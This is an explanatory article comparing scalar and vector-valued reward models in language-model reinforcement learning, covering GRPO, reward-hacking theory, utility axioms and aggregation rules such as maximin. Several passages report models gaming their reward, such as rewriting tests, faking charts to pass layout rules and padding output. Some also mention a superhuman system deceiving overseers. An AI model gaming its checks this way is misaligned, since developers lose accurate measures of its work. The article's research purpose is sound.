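# Vector-valued reward models and per-objective monitoring in frontier AI training

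## How reward signals train a model, and how they are exploited

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then teach it to follow instructions by having it imitate example answers. Most developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The rating is usually a single number, called a scalar reward, even when it combines different judgements, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether it is too long. A reward vector instead lists a separate score for each objective, meaning each thing developers score a response on. Researchers disagree about whether companies that train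 the most capable ("frontier") models would benefit from keeping these scores separate. Much of the disagreement is about how training uses the scalar reward.

### From human comparisons to a score

In textbook reinforcement learning, an agent acts, observes how its surroundings change, and acts again. Language model training mostly uses a simpler version. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard setup, in which the state is a prompt from a fixed dataset, the action is the whole response, and each response receives a single reward. The model being trained is the policy, because it maps each prompt to a probability distribution over responses.

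For a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a program can often supply the reward by checking the answer. Most requests have no such check, and there developers use a reward model, a trained model that scores responses in place of a human judge. Its training data are comparisons. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developers then fit scores that would make those picks likely. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model of preference, under which the probability that an annotator picks response $y_c$ over response $y_r$ for prompt $x$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

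$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability over all recorded comparisons, where $y_c$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the chosen response scores 2 points above the rejected one, the predicted probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The loss rises to 0.69 if the scores are equal and to 2.13 if the rejected response scores 2 points higher, so the largest corrections come from pairs that the reward model misorders. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, which makes it difficult to set a minimum score.

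The scorer is a language model with a small extra output layer, called a head, which takes the network's internal representation at the end of the response and returns one number. In *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of learning from rewards, Wu (2025) finds that scalar scores are the most common format because they are simple and fit reinforcement learning algorithms directly, but lists poor interpretability among their drawbacks. Some of the information missing from the score was never in the training data. One annotator may pick a response for its accuracy and another may pick one for its brevity, but the dataset records only which response won, so a reward model trained on it lacks the separate reasons even before any scores are added together.

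### From a score to a changed model

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection. The developer samples n responses to one prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. The generating model's weights don't change. If the developer then fine-tunes the model on the selected responses, the method is called rejection sampling. Best-of-n can only select from what the model already produces, but it is still exposed to scoring errors, because a larger n makes it more likely that the sample includes a response the reward model overrates.

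Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, and with enough steps it can change it a long way. Most implementations therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model, usually the instruction-tuned model with which the run began:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

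The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In practice, the training code estimates it from responses sampled from the current model, subtracting each response's log-probability under the reference model from its log-probability under the current model. If a response has probability 0.02 under the current model and 0.001 under the reference model, the difference in natural logarithms is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty reduces the reward by 0.3. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Lambert calls this the most popular form of restraint as of 2026, and reports that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance, though the run may need more steps to reach that distance. Because the penalty measures only distance, it reduces the reward by the same amount whether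 the model drifts towards better answers or equally far towards worse ones.

The algorithm that matters most for the debate about reward vectors is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in its DeepSeekMath work and later used it at larger scale for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1; *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as a cornerstone of training models to reason. Earlier practice relied on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains an additional network to predict how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm can tell a good result from an ordinary one. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt, scores each, and uses the group as its own yardstick. The advantage of response i, meaning how much better it did than its group, is

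$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, so a good opening paragraph and a bad closing one become more or less likely together. As in PPO, a clipping rule limits how much one batch of samples can raise any token's probability.

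In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), an answer to a mathematics question gets reward 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If one answer in a group of four is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The standard deviation is also zero in that case, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

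Dividing by the standard deviation can make a small difference in reward push the model as hard as a large one. In a group of two with unequal rewards, the advantages are always +1 and −1, whether the rewards were 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.50. Lambert describes a related bias in larger groups, where questions that the model gets right or wrong on nearly every attempt have inflated advantages because their rewards vary little. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division for this reason. However, this weakens the push on hard questions where only one or two attempts succeed, and those may be the ones most worth learning from.

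Both versions of the formula take one number per response. If the scorer returns a list, the developers must either choose where in the calculation to reduce it to one number or replace the formula.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Nothing in this process checks whether a high-scoring answer is a good one. The reward is a measurable proxy for the true reward, which is what the developers want. Lambert's examples of the gap between the two include long, confident responses that score well without being more helpful, and models that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model favoured them. He also describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split a set of human comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a language model against only one of them. The language model's scores on both reward models rose at first. After roughly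 150,000 training samples, further gains on the reward model used for training stopped carrying over to the other, even though both had been fitted to the same kind of data.

In ordinary use, reward hacking means raising the training signal in a way that lowers the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average under the proxy and $J_2(\pi)$ for what it earns under the true reward. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

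$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

That is, the proxy and the true reward rank the pair in opposite order. A tie on one side does not count.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room is worth 1 to the owner but the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but less true reward (1 against 2), so the pair of rewards is hackable. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe, because no set of rooms earns more proxy reward than another while earning less true reward. Wrong weights can also make the pair hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 and the proxy counts them equally, the pair is still safe. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and the bedroom above cleaning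 only the kitchen (2 against 1), while the owner prefers the kitchen (3 against 2.5).

Skalse and colleagues prove that safe proxies of this kind are very rare. The argument is short if a policy may choose randomly at the start between two plans. Suppose a proxy and a true reward are not hackable, and neither gives every policy the same value. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both. A mixture plays the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the average reward under each function rises steadily from its minimum to its maximum, so any other policy has the same value as one mixture under the proxy (at λ = α) and one mixture under the true reward (at λ = β). If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them beats that policy under one function and loses to it under the other, which the definition forbids. So α equals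 β for every policy, and the two functions order all policies identically. With more work, they extend this result to policies whose choices depend only on the current state. Safe proxies that differ from the true reward are guaranteed to exist only when the set of policies considered is finite.

The theorem is strong partly because the definition is so strict. A single reversed pair makes a reward hackable, even if no training run would ever reach that pair, and the paper notes that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The theorem settles little about the choice between scalars and vectors, because a weighted sum of scores is almost certainly hackable in this sense, and so is each score in it.

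A later definition, from *Correlated Proxies* (2024) by Laidlaw and colleagues, is closer to what happens in training. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, as average traffic speed correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition formally and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. For a language model, the natural base policy is the model before reinforcement learning, so developers can approximate the test by checking whether a training run made the model worse.

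*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts exploits by the part of the system that fails. The mildest inflate surface features such as length, politeness or agreement with the user. Others fabricate a chain of reasoning around a guessed answer, exploit a judge's blind spots or, in coding tasks, rewrite the tests meant to check the work. The survey traces all of them to compression, in which a scorer maps many different behaviours to the same value. A valid proof and an invented one may therefore receive equal scores, and strong optimisation finds whichever is easier to produce. Adding up objectives is one source of compression. The survey lists others, including limited model capacity and pass-or-fail checking, and a longer list of scores would not remove those.

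### What the proposals would change

People who object to the single number have proposed three changes that are easy to confuse. One is to use a vector-valued reward model, which returns a score for each objective instead of the single score a standard head returns. Its developers need training labels for each objective, such as separate ratings of correctness and harmlessness. They can still apply an aggregation rule, a function that turns the vector back into one number. The most common is the weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results.

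Another proposal is to compare responses without combining their scores into a total. This requires separate scores, but they do not have to come from a multi-output reward model. They could come from a program that checks the answer, a safety classifier and a word count, for example. Finally, per-objective monitoring means recording and checking each objective's score separately during training. A team could start this immediately without changing its training algorithm, even if the optimiser uses only the sum of the scores. Each of the three can be adopted without the other two, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

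Comparison without a total usually relies on dominance, also called Pareto dominance. Response u dominates response v if u scores at least as high as v on every objective and higher on at least one:

$$u_k \ge v_k \ \text{for all } k, \quad\text{and}\quad u_k > v_k \ \text{for some } k$$

With two objectives, a response scoring (0.7, 0.5) dominates one scoring (0.6, 0.5). Responses scoring (0.7, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.5) are incomparable, because their scores differ and neither dominates the other. The non-dominated set contains every response that no other available response dominates. A weighted sum with positive weights never contradicts dominance, because a dominating response always has the higher total. The sum also ranks incomparable pairs, in an order that depends on the weights. Dominance leaves those pairs unranked, so algorithms that train on dominance need a further rule to produce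 an update.

Four invented answers to one prompt, each scored from 0 to 1 with higher always better, show what a total can do:

| Answer | Correctness | Harmlessness | Brevity | Equal-weight total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

Answer B has the highest total, even though it is mostly wrong. It scores 0.7 lower than A on correctness but 0.7 higher on brevity, so its 0.1 lead on harmlessness puts it ahead. Best-of-n selection on the total would therefore return B.

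## The case that one number is enough

Answer B came first because the total gave brevity as much weight as correctness. Doubling the weight on correctness puts A first, with 2.9 to B's 2.3. A gate, which is an aggregation rule that gives credit for secondary objectives only when a primary one is met, also puts A first. If an answer that scores below 0.5 on correctness earns nothing for harmlessness or brevity, B's reward falls to 0.2. Both changes still produce one number per answer. Defenders of the scalar reward can therefore blame the aggregation rule and argue that some single number would rank answers as the developers do.

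### Goals as rewards

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, put forward in 2004, holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-authored, goes further, proposing that intelligence itself, with abilities such as perception, language and planning, can arise from maximising one reward in a rich environment. Its main example is AlphaZero, which learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier Go researchers had set separate objectives for openings, shape, tactics and endgames, and had found it hard to make the parts work together. AlphaZero learned all these skills from the one signal. The paper also notes that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk.

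Silver and colleagues distinguish the two claims in a footnote, and the distinction matters because only the reward hypothesis is about whether a scalar can express what developers want. *Reward is enough* is about abilities, and it treats the choice of reward as fairly unimportant. It suggests that an agent that earned +1 for each round pebble might learn to navigate to beaches, persuade people to help and build a corporation that collects pebbles. That would be evidence that a simple reward can produce a capable agent, but developers who want honest and harmless answers also need the right reward.

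### What the utility axioms require

The theoretical support for the reward hypothesis comes from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theory concerns preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. A language model is a lottery in this sense because it assigns a probability to each possible response.

The theory has four axioms. Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the developers either prefer one or are indifferent. Transitivity rules out cycles: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. Independence requires that mixing A and B with the same third lottery, at the same odds, leaves the preference between them unchanged. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, illustrate this with two identically weighted coins.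 Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should prefer the coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to the coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Finally, continuity requires a break-even point. If A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, some probability $p$ makes a gamble between A and C exactly as good as B:

$$pA + (1-p)C \sim B$$

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function $u$ gives every outcome a number, such that the developers always prefer the lottery with the higher expected $u$. The numbers come from break-even points. Suppose the developers prefer a correct, concise answer to a correct, rambling one, and prefer both to a wrong one. Give the concise answer a value of 1 and the wrong answer a value of 0. If the developers are indifferent between the rambling answer and a gamble with an 80% chance of the concise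 answer and a 20% chance of the wrong one, the rambling answer is worth 0.8. That judgement may reflect several objectives, but the result is a single number. The theorem doesn't require $u$ to be a weighted sum, so it also covers gates and other interactions between objectives.

Bowling and colleagues extend the result to agents that act over many steps. Their outcomes are histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. The four axioms already give each history a utility, and the reward for a step could simply be the change in utility that it causes. However, that reward might depend on everything that happened before. To obtain a reward that depends only on the latest step, they add a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. It requires that placing the same step $t$ in front of two histories scales the strength of preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, which lies between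 0 and 1 and depends only on that step. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if utility has the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history that begins with $t$ and continues with $h$. The new axiom generalises two earlier ones from *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022). Bowling and colleagues also treat the case in which the preferences belong to a designer who may observe more than the agent does, which is the usual situation in training. For a chatbot that receives one reward per response there is only one step, so the fifth axiom has little to do. It matters more for agents that take many actions before they finish a task.

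*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies continuity as the axiom that makes scalar utilities sufficient. It builds on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, which shows that preferences satisfying the other three axioms still have a utility, but one that may be a list. Lists are compared lexicographically, so the second entry counts only if the first is tied. The paper's example is an axiom called Safety First, which names one critically unsafe outcome and ranks any lottery with any chance of that outcome, however small, below every lottery without it. No break-even point exists, so no scalar can represent the preference. The paper also cites a published reply to *Reward is enough* that argues scalar rewards can encourage unsafe behaviour where safety is critical.

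A defender of a single reward number can answer that hardly anybody gives one objective strict priority over another. A company that releases a language model accepts some small chance of a seriously harmful answer in exchange for the model's usefulness, so it has a break-even point, even if an extreme one. This seems right about most objectives, but a large weight can still give a different result from strict priority. Suppose correctness is 0 or 1 and brevity lies between 0 and 1. A weight of 2 on correctness then puts every correct answer ahead of every wrong one, but training compares average rewards. A model that is right 90% of the time with an average brevity of 0.2 scores 2.0, while a model that is right 80% of the time with an average brevity of 0.9 scores 2.5. With a higher weight, it would take a larger gain in brevity to offset the same loss of correctness, but such exchanges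 would still be possible.

Giving up the axioms also has a drawback. In an example adapted from Bowling and colleagues, developers want as much usefulness as possible, provided that average safety stays at or above zero. Plan A scores 0.5 for usefulness and 0 for safety, and plan B scores 1 and −1. Only A meets the limit, so the developers prefer it. If each plan is mixed half and half with a plan C that scores 0 and 1, the mixture with A scores 0.25 and 0.5, and the mixture with B scores 0.5 and 0. Both mixtures meet the limit and B's is more useful, so the preference reverses, which violates independence. A developer with a fixed tolerance for failures may find this reversal reasonable, but can no longer say whether A is better than B without knowing what else the model does.

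The completeness axiom is open to doubt for a different reason. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, note that anyone who writes a reward function commits to ranking every pair of outcomes, although some philosophers hold that values such as happiness and justice are incomparable. Comparing outcomes by dominance drops this axiom. Abel and colleagues do not reject scalar rewards, but they ask researchers to know what they are assuming when they use them. The assumption is easy to miss, and even Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, which compares a proxy with one true reward function, assumes that what the developers want fits in a single number.

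### Every update settles a trade-off

The practical argument for the scalar does not depend on these axioms. Each training step moves the model's parameters in one direction. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of objective k, the direction in which that objective rises fastest. A small step $d$ changes objective k by about $d \cdot g_k$.

In an invented model with two parameters, two objectives have gradients $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-0.8, 0.6)$. The objectives conflict, because moving along $g_1$ lowers the second. Equal weights give the direction (0.2, 0.6), which raises both objectives by 0.2 per unit of step size. Weights of 3 and 1 give (2.2, 0.6), which raises the first by 2.2 and lowers the second by 1.4. An algorithm without explicit weights still has to move in some direction, which has a definite effect on each objective. The same is true of methods that rank responses by dominance, since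 they must eventually make each response more or less likely.

On this view, the choice is between a trade-off that somebody wrote down and one that emerges from the details of an algorithm. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) adds rewards for correctness, length and format, and presents the weights as making their relative importance explicit. A colleague can read such a weight, object to it and rerun the experiment with another. That is an advantage, although the written weight may differ from the objective's influence in training. *ReasonXL* (2026), which trains models to reason in German, Italian, Spanish and French, gives accuracy a weight of 1.0, use of the right language 0.2 and format 0.1. If the standard GRPO formula is applied with those weights to four correct, well-formatted answers, one of them in the wrong language, the rewards differ by only 0.2. Yet the advantages are +0.58 for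 three answers and −1.73 for the fourth, the same as if the fourth had been in the right language but incorrect. In groups like these, training pushes the model as hard over language as over correctness, despite the weights. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, keeps the five-to-one ratio between accuracy and language.

### How published pipelines combine rewards

Developers' accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe many scorers, but their scores are usually combined into one number per response before the model learns from them. Published weights are most common for specialised models. *OmniSapiens* (2026), on a model of social behaviour, multiplies task accuracy by 0.8, format by 0.2 and a length penalty by 0.75, then adds the three. *CogEvol* (2026), on a system that generates teaching materials, scores slides by adding 0.6 times a vision-language model's rating to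 0.4 times a rating from layout rules. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write researched answers, uses a separate rubric, or list of criteria, for each question. A judge model marks each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the criteria have explicit weights in the final score.

Other developers combine several signals into one reward with conditional rules. In *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral grades responses on format, correctness, length and language consistency. A response in the wrong format gets 0 and no further grading, while one in the right format gets 0.1 and goes on to the other checks. *BaseReward* (2025) describes a rule that gives an answer 1 if it exactly matches the reference, and otherwise uses a reward model's score, mapped to the range from 0 to 1. This rule improved results more consistently than either exact matching or the reward model alone.

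Another approach sends each task to its own scorer. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports using rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and model-based verifiers for science and mathematics. For tasks without a checkable answer, a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about a response before judging it, estimates how likely the response is to beat a fixed reference. *AgentOmnia* (2026) routes each attempt at a task to rules, a rubric or both, and converts both kinds of result to 0 or 1. Routing removes the need to weight mathematics against writing, for example, because GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt. The balance between tasks then depends on how many prompts of each kind the developers include. *GLM-5* (2026), a model report from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes a reasoning stage with a roughly even mixture of mathematics, science,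 code and tool use, and right-or-wrong rewards from judges specific to each domain.

The same report is less definite about general conversation. It divides the goals into basic correctness, emotional intelligence and task-specific quality, and calls correctness a prerequisite for the rest. It describes "blending" rules with trained reward models and generative reward models but gives no formula or weights, so it is unclear whether a response must be correct before the other goals count or whether correctness is one term in a sum. The company's earlier report, *GLM-4.5* (2025), lists a similar combination of rules, a trained reward model and a critique model for instruction following.

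DeepSeek's methods have changed the most. As *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts, the company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rules for accuracy and format, and avoided a neural reward model because it found that such models may be hacked in large-scale training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company has also dropped conventional scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to check. The model being trained now judges responses itself, guided by rubrics. This is a weaker departure from the single number than it sounds, because the company still trains with GRPO, and its description of the judge leaves out how rubric judgements become a reward. It also trains separate specialists, with different length penalties for different levels of reasoning effort, and then merges more than ten of them into one model by minimising

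$$\sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist i and $w_i$ is a weight that usually reflects its importance. DeepSeek has moved part of the trade-off from the reward to the merging step, where a weighted sum settles it. None of these reports comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they are weak evidence about how those companies combine rewards.

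### Whether developers can write the number down

The utility theorem assumes preferences that already rank every lottery. Bowling and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm can construct the reward from such preferences, but no company has a consistent set of break-even points for everything its model might write. In practice, developers make a first guess and revise it after seeing how it affects the model's behavior.

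*LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes one such process of trial and error. When the researchers rewarded only the right final label, the model learned to guess, and its reasoning became much shorter after about 70 training steps. They added a reward that grew with length, and the model filled its context window with repetitive nonsense while its accuracy collapsed. They next tried a penalty that steered responses towards a target length, and finally gave the length bonus only when the answer was correct. The last version is still a scalar, which supports the claim that a better one existed, but the researchers found it by watching which objective the model had sacrificed.

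Sometimes the result does not show which scalar is better. *How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write step-by-step instructions, with and without a reward for matching the length of a reference answer. Without the length reward, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.0 on the project's benchmark and averaged 149 tokens. With it, the model scored 48.6 and averaged 97 tokens, almost exactly the reference length. The researchers used the length reward in their main runs despite the lower scores. The shorter answers may have lost useful detail, or only padding that the benchmark overrates. Which it is depends on what the researchers want, and the utility theorem assumes that they have already decided.

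A weight that suits a model early in training may not suit it later. Suppose each point of brevity is worth 0.2 in a correct answer and nothing in a wrong one. If the model is right 30% of the time, making every answer one point briefer is worth 0.06 on average. Once it is right 90% of the time, the same change is worth 0.18, so in a plain sum, a fixed weight set for one stage would be wrong by a factor of three at the other. A gate that counts brevity only in correct answers solves this problem because it checks each answer separately.

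Changing the layout rules' weight of 0.4 would not have solved the problem in *CogEvol*, because the scores no longer measured what they had before. The rules went through five versions, each of which fixed something the model had just learned to exploit. At one point the model imitated charts with styled text to avoid the rules for real charts. Until the developers added a penalty for fake charts, a page could get a high score from the rules with either a well-drawn chart or no chart at all.

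## The case for keeping the scores separate

Adding scores together creates the same kind of ambiguity. In the earlier example, answer A scored 0.9 for correctness, 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.3 for brevity, for a total of 2.0. An answer that scored 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8 would have the same total, even though its correctness score is less than half as high. Developers who store only the total can't tell the two answers apart later, or find out how a different aggregation rule would have ranked them. Much of the case for vector-valued rewards depends on how developers could use the separate scores if they kept them.

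### The reply to "Reward is enough"

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) responds to Silver and colleagues' claim that intelligence can arise from maximising one reward. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a scalar may be enough for some abilities, such as acquiring knowledge or imitating others, but object to using one for decisions that involve conflicting goals. They point out that weighted sums cannot produce every worthwhile trade-off, and that a strict order of priority, like the one in the Safety First axiom, has no scalar representation. They also dispute the claim that scalar methods are more general. A scalar is a vector with one entry, so a method built for vectors also works on scalars, but not the reverse.

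Vamplew and colleagues find support for separate scores in biology. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, but it produced animals with separate drives for food, water, company and the avoidance of pain. The brain may put these drives on a common scale when it chooses an action, but their weights change with circumstances, so food counts for more when an animal is hungry. Vamplew and colleagues concede that an artificial agent trained on one number might develop separate internal goals in a similar way, but they think it is more practical to design them in. The biological evidence is suggestive at best, because it shows how animals make decisions, not which signal is better for training a language model.

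A more practical argument is that trade-offs may need to change after training. The engineers of a self-driving car must balance travel time, energy use and the risk of harm, but they are rarely ethicists or lawyers and are unlikely to get the balance right the first time. Vamplew and colleagues therefore propose a cycle of review and adjustment. Training produces a set of policies, each best under a different trade-off, and the system runs one. If an overseer dislikes the results, the system can switch to another policy without retraining. It needs more training only if the estimates for some objective were wrong, and a redesign only if an objective was missing.

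Language models can do something similar with a single set of parameters. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, trained Mistral-7B with separate scores for helpfulness and verbosity. Each training prompt included a randomly chosen pair of weights for the two scores. The model wrote several responses to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those with the highest weighted total. After training, a user who wanted shorter answers could specify weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity in the prompt. A reward model that returned only a total could not have picked different responses for different weights. However, the experiment covered only two objectives, and each user's trade-off was still a weighted sum.

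Vamplew and colleagues' last argument is about safety. They compare Silver and colleagues' pebble collector to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent, told to make as many paperclips as possible, enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource. They cite researchers who propose that agents aim for a satisfactory result instead of the largest possible one, or include safety and ethics among their objectives. Developers could apply both remedies to a scalar reward by capping the reward for pebbles and subtracting a large penalty for harm. An agent that maximised every entry of a vector without limit might be no safer. The separate scores help more with oversight, because a reviewer can see which trade-off led to a bad decision and what a different one would have produced. Vamplew and colleagues expect this to make advanced systems more transparent, but acknowledge that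 a superhuman system might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complex for them to follow.

### What a weighted sum cannot choose

The limit on weighted sums is easiest to see with an aggregation rule called maximin, which rates each answer by its lowest score and picks the answer for which that score is highest. The four answers from the earlier example have these scores for correctness, harmlessness and brevity:

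| Answer | Scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.8, 0.3) | 0.3 |
| B | (0.2, 0.9, 1.0) | 0.2 |
| C | (0.8, 0.7, 0.2) | 0.2 |
| D | (0.6, 0.8, 0.5) | 0.5 |

Maximin picks D. No weighted sum with non-negative weights can do the same. Call the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. D has a higher total than A only if its gain in brevity outweighs its loss in correctness:

$$0.2\,w_3 > 0.3\,w_1, \quad\text{so}\quad w_3 > 1.5\,w_1$$

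D has a higher total than B only if its gain in correctness outweighs its losses on the other two objectives:

$$0.4\,w_1 > 0.1\,w_2 + 0.5\,w_3, \quad\text{so}\quad w_3 < 0.8\,w_1 - 0.2\,w_2$$

No weighted sum selects D, because the weight on brevity would have to be both above 1.5 times the weight on correctness and below 0.8 times it. Yet D is not an obviously bad answer, since none of the other three dominates it. Vamplew and colleagues explain geometrically that if the non-dominated options form a curve, weighted sums miss any that lie where the curve bends inwards.

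D may not be the answer developers should want. Answer A is more correct and equally harmless, and it loses under maximin only because it is long. The result also depends on how the scores are scaled. If brevity were scored from 0.5 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, with the answers in the same order, A's lowest score would be 0.65 and D's would be 0.6, so A would win.

Maximin is still a scalar rule. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that any function of this kind gives every policy a single value and so ranks all policies. The example therefore supports the view that some scalar can express what the developers want. But the developers need the separate scores to calculate it, because they cannot recover the lowest score from a total.

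### Mixing answers

Supporters of weighted sums have a good reply. A language model chooses its responses at random, so it doesn't have to give the same one every time. If it gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, its average scores are

$$0.6\,(0.9,\,0.8,\,0.3) + 0.4\,(0.2,\,0.9,\,1.0) = (0.62,\ 0.84,\ 0.58)$$

which beats D on every objective. This also explains why D never has the highest total. Under any weights, the mixture's total lies between the totals of A and B, so if the mixture beats D, at least one of A and B must beat it too. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, note that carefully designed mixtures can fill the gaps in the curve in this way. The design matters because a weighted sum doesn't choose the proportions. It favours A alone or B alone, unless the two totals are exactly equal, and then every mixture of them is equally good.

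The reply works if developers care only about averages. Research on multi-objective reinforcement learning distinguishes two ways to apply an aggregation rule $u$ to a vector of scores $\mathbf{r}$. The scalarised expected return averages the scores first and then applies the rule. The expected scalarised return applies the rule to each outcome and then averages the results:

$$\text{scalarised expected return} = u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{r}]\big), \qquad \text{expected scalarised return} = \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{r})\big]$$

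The two are always equal for a weighted sum, but with maximin they can disagree about the same policies:

| Policy | Lowest average score (scalarised expected return) | Average lowest score (expected scalarised return) |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Always B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Always D | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A 60%, B 40% | 0.58 | 0.26 |

The mixture is best if only the averages matter, but worse than both D and A if each answer counts separately. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a starker case, in which the scoring rule multiplies two objectives. One policy averages 1.5 per step on both objectives, but in any single run it earns nothing on one of them. The other averages 1 on both. The first policy wins by 2.25 to 1 if the rule is applied to the averages, but scores zero in every run if the rule is applied to each run separately.

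Mertens and colleagues illustrate when each measure is appropriate. A company that processes many videos a day can judge its system by average speed, delay and power consumption. A patient undergoes a treatment once and cares about their own result, not the average patient's. Many chatbot users are like the patient. Someone who receives B gets a mostly wrong answer, and it doesn't help them that other people received A. So if each answer must be acceptable, the developers have to apply the rule to each answer and can't substitute the mixture for D.

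Developers can do this without changing GRPO by using each response's lowest score as its reward. Some objectives may still matter only on average. A company might require every answer to be correct but let length vary, as long as the typical answer is short. Mertens and colleagues describe a similar problem in scheduling work with toxic substances, where the employer has to limit the dose over a day, a month and several months. They argue that researchers lack methods that optimise for effects on all these timescales at once.

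### Softer versions of maximin

Strict maximin becomes harder to use as objectives are added. At a 2021 workshop, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, considered an agent that compares every action with doing nothing, which scores zero. If the agent has dozens of objectives, almost any action will be slightly negative on one of them, so maximin will nearly always favour doing nothing. Their alternative transforms each score before adding, so that losses count for more than gains of the same size. With a scale factor of 1, the most successful version is

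$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{if } x \le 0 \end{cases}$$

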